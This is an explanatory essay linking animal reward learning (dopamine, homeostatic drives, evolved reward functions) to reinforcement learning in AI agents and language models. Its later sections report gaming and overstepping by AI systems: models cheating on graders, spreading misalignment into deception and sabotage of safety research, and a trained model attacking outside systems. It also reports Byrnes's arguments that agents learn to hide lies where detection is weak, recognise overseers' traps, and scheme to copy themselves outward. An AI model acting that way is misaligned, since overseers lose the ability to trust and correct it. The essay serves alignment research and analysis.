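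Byrnes's proposal predicts that early in training, when the amygdala has learned about the light but the cerebellum has not, the dopamine response should come later than it does in a fully trained animal. He published the idea without checking whether data to test it existed. A reader thought the prediction was probably right, but the paper they cited was about the cerebellum's role in motor learning and did not measure dopamine. A more direct test would be to silence the fibres from the cerebellum to the ventral tegmental area in a trained animal. If Byrnes is right, the dopamine response to the light should still occur, but only after the amygdala has responded.

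## Simulated agents with built-in drives

Researchers have to infer an animal's innate reward function from behaviour and anatomy, but they write a simulated agent's themselves, so they can check how much of the agent's behaviour was already in the code. If a programmer rewards an agent for helping others and it then helps them, researchers learn little from the experiment about where helpfulness comes from.

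### Reward as a return to balance

One influential recipe for an innate reward function comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Each bodily variable, such as energy, water or temperature, has a set point. The drive, D, is the distance between the body's current state and its set points, and the reward is the fall in that distance. With two variables, both set points at 10 and straight-line distance:

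D = √((10 − energy)² + (10 − water)²)

reward = D before − D after

The table shows the reward for food that adds 3 to energy.

| Energy | Water | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6.32 | 3.61 | 2.72 |
| 9 | 8 | 2.24 | 2.83 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 2 | 10.00 | 8.54 | 1.46 |

In the second row, the food raises energy to 12, past its set point, so eating is punishing. In the third, the agent is as hungry as in the first but much thirstier, and the food is worth less to it. Real needs also compete in this way; hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

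With straight-line distance, if water is at its set point, the food gives a reward of 3 whether energy is at 4 or at 7, although rats work harder for food when they are hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin therefore allow the drive to rise more steeply as the deficit grows. In one version, when only energy is off its set point, the drive is the square of the deficit. The food then yields 36 − 9 = 27 at an energy of 4 and 9 − 0 = 9 at an energy of 7. Squaring the deficit also makes the agent avoid risk. At an energy of 4, a guaranteed 3 units yields 27, while an even chance of 6 units or nothing yields 18 on average. The researchers chose the shape of the drive function to produce these effects, so the agent did not discover them.

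Anticipation is more plausibly something the agent learned. When animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue, their body temperature fell at first, but this effect disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin gave simulated agents a choice at the cue between a warming response and doing nothing. The agents gradually learned to warm up in advance, because this kept their temperature closer to the set point over the following hours. Keramati and Gutkin did not reward anticipation itself, though they had made warming one of only two options.

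The model adds a reason for discounting to the three that Jensen lists. If γ is 1, the rewards over any period add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because everything in between cancels. An agent that nearly starved and then recovered would earn as much as one that stayed well fed. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when γ is below 1, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations.

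An agent that learns only from experience can explore without killing itself when danger builds up gradually. In another simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from their set point and could move one unit at a time in either direction. None strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 trials, because each step away was punishing and made the next one less likely. This does not protect an agent from sudden dangers, such as a predator that can kill at the first encounter.

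A more serious difficulty is that food takes time to digest, but dopamine neurons respond to it at once. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much drive will fall. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Their agents behaved the same way, but only because the researchers had set the estimate for stomach water to zero. Basing reward on this estimate also brings the model closer to Berridge's incentive view, since relief no longer rewards the animal unless it can taste what brings the relief. The model explains the appeal of saccharin as an overestimate of the coming fall in drive, but does not establish how much of the estimate is innate.

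More recent agents have to move around to meet their needs. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent explores an unknown space and learns where its resources are. It is guided only by the state of its own body, not by a reward for reaching particular places, so its routes emerge from learning.

A designer's guess about how strong a robot's drive should be may not be the best setting. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes small wheeled robots with a controller modelled on the basal ganglia. The researchers set the strength with which hunger drove exploration to 0.6 by hand, then let simulated evolution adjust it. It fell to 0.48, −0.19 and 0.13 in three runs, so in the second run hunger discouraged exploration. An innate reflex to avoid obstacles also weakened in every run. These weights affected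 the choice of behaviour directly, not through reward, but a hand-written reward function could be just as far from the best one.

### Searching for a reward function

Evolution can also shape the reward function itself. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave each simulated creature two small neural networks. The action network selected movements, starting from inherited weights that learning then changed. The evaluation network scored how good the current situation was and stayed fixed for life. A creature's reward was the change in this score from one moment to the next, much as reward in Keramati and Gutkin's model is the change in drive. The creatures lived among plants, predators, walls and sheltering trees, and the researchers gave them no goal other than surviving and reproducing. Populations with both learning and evolution did better than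 those with only one.

The original report gave no learning rates or statistical tests. In the preprint *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps with each kind of creature. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone and 837 for evolution alone, which supports the original ranking. But creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than those with evolution alone, perhaps because 2,000 steps allow few generations. Adding evolution to learning gained only 60 steps, which is weak evidence that the creatures had evolved good goals.

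Ackley and Littman ran one population for millions of steps and saw two slower effects. Some learned behaviours, such as approaching plants, became innate. Once creatures inherited good enough reflexes, selection stopped removing bad evaluation networks, because behaviour no longer depended on them. An evolved reward function can therefore decay while the creature continues to behave sensibly.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto asked which reward function best serves an agent's fitness. The obvious answer is fitness itself, so an agent whose fitness depends on eating should be rewarded only for eating. They and Jonathan Sorg tested this answer in two tasks in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010).

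In the first simulation, an agent moved around a grid of 36 squares with a box in each of two corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and counted how much food the agents ate with each.

The best reward function rewarded eating and set the penalty for hunger at 0.01 while a box was opening and 0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward "played" with the empty boxes, learned the way between them and were ready when food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box. When play was rewarded too much, some agents kept the boxes open and neglected to eat.

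The second task had three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared in one of the other two corridors, and the agent couldn't see it without going there.

| What the agent got reward for | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and doing what it had not done recently (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

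The agent did so badly when rewarded only for eating because its planning wrongly treated the current observation as containing everything relevant. It kept predicting food where it had found food before, and got stuck. The large reward for novelty overcame this.

The search found these weights, but the researchers had chosen box-opening and novelty as events a reward function could depend on. The experiments therefore show why evolution might favour play and curiosity once a brain can detect the relevant events, but they don't explain how the detectors arise. Singh and colleagues also point out that an agent with enough time and a good enough learning method would need no reward except fitness. The best reward function makes up for the weaknesses of a particular learner, so copying a rat's reward function into an agent with a different memory or lifespan might not produce a rat's behaviour,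 or even good behaviour.

### Fear, company and helping

Kenji Doya, who proposed the division of learning between cerebellum, basal ganglia and cortex, has since used simulated evolution to study fear. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), Kanagawa and Doya let prey and predators evolve together. Each animal inherited four reward weights, w, with some mutation, but had to learn all its behaviour from scratch. Its reward at each step was:

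r = w(eat) × items eaten + 0.01 × w(act) × effort + 0.1 × w(prey) × nearness of prey + 0.1 × w(pred) × nearness of a predator

Nearness runs from 0 to 1. A prey animal with a predator weight of −20 would lose 1 point for every step with a predator at a nearness of 0.5. All the weights started near zero, and each run lasted about 500 generations of prey.

In three of the five runs, prey evolved a negative predator weight, which amounts to an innate fear. In the other two, the weight was positive, so prey found the sight of predators rewarding. Those prey also evolved a strong attraction to one another, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that safety in numbers had replaced individual escape. One run produced both strategies in the same population. One lineage stayed in groups, while another was more solitary and turned away more sharply from predators. The solitary lineage eventually became the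 larger of the two.

When predators had wider mouths and so caught prey more easily, the prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger attraction to other prey. They did not evolve a fear of stationary pits, although falling into one took away as much energy as ten items of food provided. Kanagawa and Doya take this as a sign that active hunters matter, but the pits, besides not moving, also did not kill outright as predators did.

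Fear and sociability were not built into the reward in this simulation. Either weight could evolve to be positive or negative, and the sign was sometimes surprising. But the simulated animals had ready-made sensors that distinguished predators from prey. Making that distinction is the hard part of the problem in a real brain, which is why Byrnes proposes an innate detector in the colliculus.

So far, programmers have had to do more to give agents concern for others. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built a simple game based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two agents each had high or low energy. Only one, the possessor, had food, and at each step it could eat or pass food to its partner. High energy dropped to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and the game ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a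 row. They compared four versions of the possessor.

| Version | Can see its partner's energy | Partner's drive adds to its own | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | Hardly ever to share |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Hardly ever to share |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | To share often, whether or not its partner needed food |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | To share mainly when its partner was low |

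The result follows almost directly from the reward. The drive is 3.00 at low energy and 0.05 at high energy, so eating reduces a low-energy agent's drive by about 2.94. In the last two versions, half the partner's drive counts as the possessor's own, so feeding a hungry partner reduces the possessor's drive by about 1.47. In the first two, it has no effect on the possessor's drive. Yoshida and Man built concern for the partner into the reward, and only the timing of the help emerged.

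The negative result is more informative because it shows that an agent can know another is starving and still have no reason to act on it. Yoshida and Man report the same pattern in a larger world where either agent could be injured and would then depend on the other for food. Even though either might later need help, the agents did not share without the added term.

In a further experiment, the possessor could no longer read its partner's energy directly. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its internal state. The possessor learned to decode its own expressions, using its own state as the right answer, and then applied the decoder to its partner. Byrnes's short-term predictors use the same kind of supervised learning. The experiment shows how an innate concern could become attached to a learned signal, though the decoder worked partly because the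 researchers had given both agents the same link between state and expression.

### When the agent learns a different goal

Even a carefully written reward function doesn't determine what an agent will pursue. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

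The reward in this case was correct, so this was not reward hacking, which exploits a badly chosen reward. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured the goal its designers intended. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two further cases from the same research. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Other agents learned to open chests with keys in levels where keys were scarce, and kept collecting keys when they had far more than they could use.

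Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins wherever they were.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a newer approach, which trains an agent to minimise its worst regret. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent earned in a level and the most it could have earned there. If the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always misses it there loses only 0.01 points on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But its regret in that level is the full 10 points. In the paper's experiments, agents that did badly on the true goal were still competent at the unintended one, which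 confirms that they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn.

Minimising regret still requires at least some levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and a designer may not know which levels those are. A homeostatic agent has the same weakness. If everything red in its training world is food, the agent could learn to seek red things even if its hunger drive is perfectly written.

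## Language models trained with reward

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage uses a supervised error rather than a reward, because the training program shows the model which token actually came next. Companies then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a score for a whole answer. The score may come from a second model that imitates human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the answer.

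### How a score changes the model

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for its mathematics model. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program scores each one and compares it with the rest. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for a checker that awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

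advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose only the first of four answers is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 for the right answer and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong answer. The program then adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to make the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

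| Right answers out of four | Score minus average (right / wrong) | Advantage (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 / −0.75 | 0.58 / −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

The middle column is Rescorla and Wagner's prediction error, with the group average in place of the learned prediction V. When all four answers are right, the model learns nothing from them, just as a rat learns nothing from juice it fully expected.

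A rat's expectation of reward comes from earlier trials, while GRPO calculates a new one for each group of answers. Older methods train a second network as a critic, which GRPO leaves out to save computing. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes rare results count for more, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. For example, a single right answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.87.

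GRPO also assigns credit crudely, because every token in an answer usually gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes a pointless detour more likely if the answer was right, and makes nine good steps less likely if a tenth, bad step made the answer wrong. A TD learner with accurate values would pick out the step at which the chance of success fell.

Language models lack much of what animals use to learn from reward. Hunger makes food more valuable to a rat, but a language model has no bodily needs that could change the value of a right answer. It also has no innate sensors. The checker is separate software, and its score normally changes the model's weights without appearing in its input. A rat learns throughout its life, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed once people are using it. The model can still adapt to what it has just read within a conversation (in-context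 learning).

### Looking for reward signals inside the model

In-context learning can include learning from reward. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a simple text game. The model chose left or right to enter one of two states, which earned nothing, and then chose left or right again for a reward. It played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds. Its choices improved without any change to its weights, and a Q-learning model described those choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards. A smaller version of Llama did no better than chance.

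The researchers then looked for TD errors in Llama's internal activity. Each number in that activity can contribute to many concepts, so they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent the activity as a combination of a few simpler features. One feature, about two-fifths of the way through the model, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. The feature's activity jumped when the researchers changed the rewards without warning.

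Switching this feature off made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature least related to the TD error did not make its choices less like a Q-learner's. This is better evidence than the correlation, which explains only about a third of the variation and was the highest among very many candidates. But the comparison feature may have been inactive for most of the game, in which case switching it off would be a weak control.

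In another experiment, Llama read about Q-learning agents moving around a grid and predicted their next moves. It again had features that followed the TD error, although the agents, not Llama, received the rewards. In a third, it read a sequence of places generated by a random walk, with no rewards, and features still resembled the errors of a TD learner predicting which places would follow. (The human cerebellum also signals prediction errors for images that have nothing to do with reward.) Llama may therefore have learned a general method of prediction from text, and the TD-like features do not show that it wanted the points.

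In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied models solving mathematics problems, including some trained with reinforcement learning. They trained a small network (a probe) to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The probe worked almost as well when it could read less than 1 per cent of the "neurons" (single numbers in that activity). Xu and colleagues call the neurons in this small fraction value neurons.

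To find "dopamine neurons", the researchers split each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If 2 of 10 attempts succeeded before a paragraph and 7 of 10 after it, the model's chance of success rose from 0.2 to 0.7, which is a TD error of 0.5 if γ is 1. A second probe could predict these errors from a similarly small set of neurons. However, the researchers kept only errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, so the result provides little evidence about smaller ones.

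They then set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one early layer to zero.

| Test | Type of question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random neurons barely affected accuracy on MATH500, but zeroing the value neurons in another layer reduced it to 1.2 per cent. This drop is larger than one would expect from losing an estimate of success, since a student who cannot tell how well an exam is going can still do the sums. The neurons may have other functions that reasoning depends on. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons overlap with those that have unusually large activity.

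Before the model has written anything, the value neurons also predict success only slightly better than question length does. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the neurons average 0.67 and question length averages 0.62.

The signal differs from dopamine in what it does. Dopamine changes an animal's synapses, whereas the training program in GRPO calculates the advantage from the checker's scores without using the "dopamine neurons". When Xu and colleagues used the second probe to pick the best of four possible next steps, accuracy across three models averaged 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for random picks. This shows that researchers can use the signal, but not that the models learn from it on their own.

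### When cheating earns the reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward, including behavior nobody meant to encourage. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins constantly. OpenAI had built a scoring model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Reinforcing those answers could produce the habit whether or not ChatGPT wanted a high score.

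Cheating can spread in a similar way. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a number puzzle that a model could either solve or appear to solve by interfering with the test. They checked the arithmetic separately to measure exactly how often models cheated. Models learned to cheat even when only 1 per cent of the examples they first learned from contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

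In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a study of reward hacking under conditions close to the company's real training. According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. The best-known earlier example was a model that learned to write insecure code and then began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

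Anthropic tried to correct the problem with further training on human feedback. The models then behaved well in casual conversation but still misbehaved in more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better. The researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, and models that learned to cheat then misbehaved much less in other ways.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Misalignment rose only in models that learned to cheat, and it rose when they began cheating. When the prompts presented cheating as acceptable, models that cheated scored about as well on alignment tests as models that had never cheated.

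The checker gives a successful cheat the same reward whether or not the prompt permits it. Byrnes calls this a behaviorist reward because it depends on what the model does and not on why. Rogero's explanation is that a model with permission is still following instructions when it cheats, so the reward strengthens obedience along with cheating. Without permission, the reward strengthens cheating against the developer's wishes, and that disposition could also lead to deception or sabotage. As in the CoinRun game, the reward alone does not determine what the model learns, but here the uncertainty is about what kind of character the model learns to associate with cheating. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about cheats before it receives any reward, which may be why one sentence in the prompt can make such a difference.

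In *Shallow Beliefs*, researchers trained a model on invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express this view consistently, even in debate, but the training did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### What permission changes, and what it hides

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in supervised training, without reinforcement learning. They trained a small model on programming answers that passed the one visible test but did not solve the problem. When the training prompts explicitly asked for such answers, the model later cheated less and solved more problems on normal prompts.

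In most of their experiments, the instructions that most strongly provoked the bad behaviour before training also best prevented it afterwards. This resembles blocking, in which an animal doesn't learn about a second cue because the first already predicts the outcome, leaving no error to learn from. Similarly, if an instruction already makes a model cheat, training it with that instruction on examples of cheating produces little error, so its behaviour without the instruction changes little.

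One result fits this comparison less well. Before training, none of the instructions made the model in the programming experiment cheat, yet they still reduced its cheating afterwards. Rescorla and Wagner's rule could account for this, because two new cues presented together share the error, so each gains less than it would alone. But nobody has established that language models work this way, and small changes in wording can matter more than the analogy suggests. In an experiment on flattery, telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

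The unwanted behaviour may also be hidden rather than absent. Tan and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained a model on insecure code while instructing it to be malicious. The model behaved well under normal prompts, but the misalignment came back when it was told that it was evil, and to some degree when it was told only that it wrote code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that even an instruction with the opposite meaning could bring the misalignment back if it resembled the one used in training. They saw similar effects when they mixed good examples in with the bad ones. After training on recipes, 20 per cent of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a general question about making money quickly, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the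 maritime industry.

Permission worked better when the model trained on answers it had written itself, or on answers that included reasoning, but some conditional misalignment remained. Both kinds of training are closer to real reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues did not test directly. Their results weaken the claim that permission gives a model a different goal. Permission may instead change the model's disposition in most situations and leave the old one in place in the rest.

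### Models that seek the score

Cheating is common in recent models. In June 2026, the testing organisation METR tried to estimate the length of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, and says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

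A high rate of cheating does not show whether a model has picked up a few tricks that used to work or is working out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward-seeking" only for a model whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of the paper's tests, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 when stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

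To measure reward-seeking, researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain programming style and users prefer the alternative. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy uses the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points towards what graders reward. A model that favoured the style regardless of who preferred it would use it equally often in both cases.

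Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The method seems to measure the right thing, because another model's gap rose from 33 to 86 points after that model learned to cheat.

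This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behaviour depend on the source of its reward. The test cannot show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The evidence also comes from a single training run, without the safety training that a released model would receive.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model, Hacker-Opus, that Anthropic trained on 80 real training tasks in which it knew the model could cheat. In simulations, the model then attacked outside computer systems and interfered with its own scoring to get a better result, and its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. The same model had never made an unauthorised attack before this training. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking during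 training may have contributed to real incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving would earn no reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond its task. The models in Anthropic's 2025 study had also learned to cheat, but they did sabotage safety research. The two studies used different models and training tasks, so it is unclear what caused the difference.

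## Would brain-like reward machinery give an artificial agent human-like goals?

Hacker-Opus came to seek a grader's approval without hunger, pain or a childhood. Copying the brain's reward machinery might not be enough to give an agent more human goals, because a person's goals depend on at least four things: the rule that turns rewards into values, the reward function, the body and senses that inform it, and an upbringing. An agent could match a human in one of these and differ in the rest.

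| What would have to match | What brain research can specify today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | An error close to the TD error, and a plausible circuit for the subtraction | How the amygdala, striatum, cortex and cerebellum divide the work |
| Reward function | Some bodily drives, such as thirst and salt appetite, and a few social circuits in mice | A working formula for any human social drive |
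| Body and senses | The main signals about food, water and injury, and a detector for looming shapes in mice | The innate cues by which people recognise other people |
| Upbringing | Very little | How particular experiences lead to particular values |

Only the learning rule is close to something an engineer could program.

The effect of upbringing also depends on the reward function. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as reinforcement and punishment. Approval can teach a child only if the child finds it rewarding. If an artificial agent had a human upbringing but didn't find approval rewarding, it might learn what the norms are but have no reason to follow them.

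### Learning without caring

Byrnes works on what he calls brain-like AGI, a future artificial general intelligence that learns much as the brain does. He expects it to be an actor-critic system with a model of the world, so it can imagine a plan's consequences and have the critic value them before it acts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes the reward function as a slot in the program that programmers can fill however they like. If they fill it with profit or test scores, nothing else in the program supplies compassion. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts that without new techniques, superintelligent AI (ASI) would lie and steal whenever that served its ends, and would not care whether people lived or died.

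In Yoshida and Man's simulation, agents let a visibly starving partner go hungry unless the partner's need counted towards their own reward, which supports the first part of this argument. The forecast of ruthlessness needs more support, because an agent without compassion could still have modest goals.

People who lack ordinary social feeling are the nearest human comparison. Byrnes suggests that in some of them, weak bodily reactions to other people reduce social rewards but leave hunger and other drives at normal strength. If he is right, these people have the usual learning rule, a human body and often an ordinary upbringing, but care much less about others.

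His explanation is speculative, and a lack of concern doesn't prove that a drive is missing. One reader told Byrnes that they felt almost no concern or guilt, but had been intensely emotional as a child and may have learned to suppress feelings that were too painful. The same reader cared a great deal about being liked. This suggests that a person can want others' approval without feeling much concern for them, though a single self-report is weak evidence.

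### Why punishing lies can teach concealment

Most reward functions in AI are behaviorist in Byrnes's sense, so they respond only to what the agent does and what happens in the world. Suppose that a lie gains an agent 1 point and costs it 5 if a supervisor detects it. With p as the chance of detection:

expected reward from lying = 1 − 5p

Lying pays whenever p is below 0.2. Raising the penalty to 50 lowers this threshold to 0.02 but does not remove it.

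Now suppose the supervisor detects 90 per cent of lies about test results, but only 10 per cent of lies about how carefully the agent checked them. The average reward is −3.5 for the first kind of lie and +0.5 for the second. If both are equally common, the average reward for lying is −1.5, so a crude learner that treats all lies alike will stop lying. A better learner will tell the two kinds apart and stop only the first, because only detected lies are penalised.

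Byrnes concludes that such an agent would eventually scheme, behaving well while looking for a safe opportunity to do something much worse, such as copying itself to outside computers and gathering money and power. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that the desire to do such things could grow gradually from small violations that went unpunished.

Researchers could set traps, offering the agent fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes thinks this would only make the agent better at recognising traps. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times but would still leave if the guards were gone and the gate stood open. But the prisoner wanted freedom before the first punishment. The comparison therefore assumes that training gives an agent a similar wish, which is the point in dispute.

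Another hope is that an agent will learn "be honest" before "be honest except when nobody will notice", because the first rule is simpler. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues the opposite. Both rules require the agent to model what the other person believes, but the second is more directly linked to something the agent can observe, since people get annoyed when they discover a lie.

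One reader objected that developers reward an agent for its behavior over a limited period, so training would not reward a plot that succeeds years later. Byrnes answered that people plan far beyond anything that has ever rewarded them, and mentioned his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan. The reader also thought that oversight only has to be good enough that the agent cannot exploit it systematically. Byrnes replied that he was arguing about what the agent would want, not whether it would get the chance to act on it. This makes his claim hard to test, because an agent that wants to scheme and one that doesn't will behave alike while supervision works.

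The arithmetic shows which behaviour a reward favours, but not the agent's motive for it. The experiments on inoculation prompting suggest that reward alone doesn't determine the motive. But the models in those experiments had already learned from a vast amount of human text, and Byrnes is mainly concerned with agents that have not.

### Rewarding thoughts

Byrnes's alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. In *Social drives 1*, he proposes that one circuit in the human hypothalamus and brainstem produces four kinds of social reward. The kind a person feels depends on whether they see someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

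| How the person sees the other | The other is thinking about something else | The other is thinking about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: pleasure when the friend is happy | Approval reward: pleasure when the friend thinks well of them |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: pleasure when the enemy suffers | Provocation reward: pleasure in picking a fight |

Byrnes would probably leave both enemy rewards out of a machine. Nobody has found the neurons for this circuit, but he expects them to be among the many small cell groups of the hypothalamus that researchers have not yet studied.

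To explain how a thought can produce reward, he uses the example of a spider. Suppose that seeing a large spider gives a reward of −1. A person who knows that one is behind the sofa may at first give the situation a value of −1 too. But the innate detector responds only to a spider in view, so while the spider is hidden, or the person's eyes are closed, the reward is 0 and the error is 0 − (−1) = +1. After enough such errors, the value rises to 0 and the person is calm with a spider in the room.

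Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this through thought assessors, which learn to predict an innate reaction and can then trigger it themselves. The thought of the hidden spider now produces a real negative reward, so the fear lasts. Similarly, innate detectors for faces, voices and touch would train an assessor that recognises other people. It would learn only while someone was physically present, but would keep responding to thoughts about absent people. He uses this to explain why most of us don't gradually unlearn concern for friends who are out of sight.

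If such a reward subtracts 2 points for the thought of deceiving a friend, whether or not the friend finds out, the expected reward for the lie becomes 1 − 2 − 5p. This is negative even when detection is impossible (p = 0).

But the agent can also avoid the penalty by avoiding the thought. Byrnes recognises that people do this when they look away from suffering, decide that the sufferer is really fine, or come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as less than a person. A reward that depends on the agent's thoughts therefore gives the agent a reason to manage them. Byrnes also thinks that one such reward, curiosity, which depends on what the agent knows as well as what it does, makes misalignment worse.

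He argues that sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an agent that wanted only to make people feel good might strap them to tables and drug them. In humans, approval reward counteracts this tendency. People enjoy imagining how they look to those they admire, and he guesses that some do so thousands of times a day. This makes them proud of being honest, helpful or loyal, even when alone, but it also leads to flattery and status-seeking. A powerful AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into admiring it.

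In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both ways on whether pride would survive when nobody could catch or punish the agent. He points out that unchecked power corrupts people, but he also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, remained fairly humble. Lee's government jailed opponents without trial, so the example is weaker than Byrnes needs.

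He also worries about which beings the agent would care about. People feel sympathy for some pets and teddy bears but have often felt none for slaves, and an agent's sympathy could be narrower or wider than ours in ways its designers did not expect.

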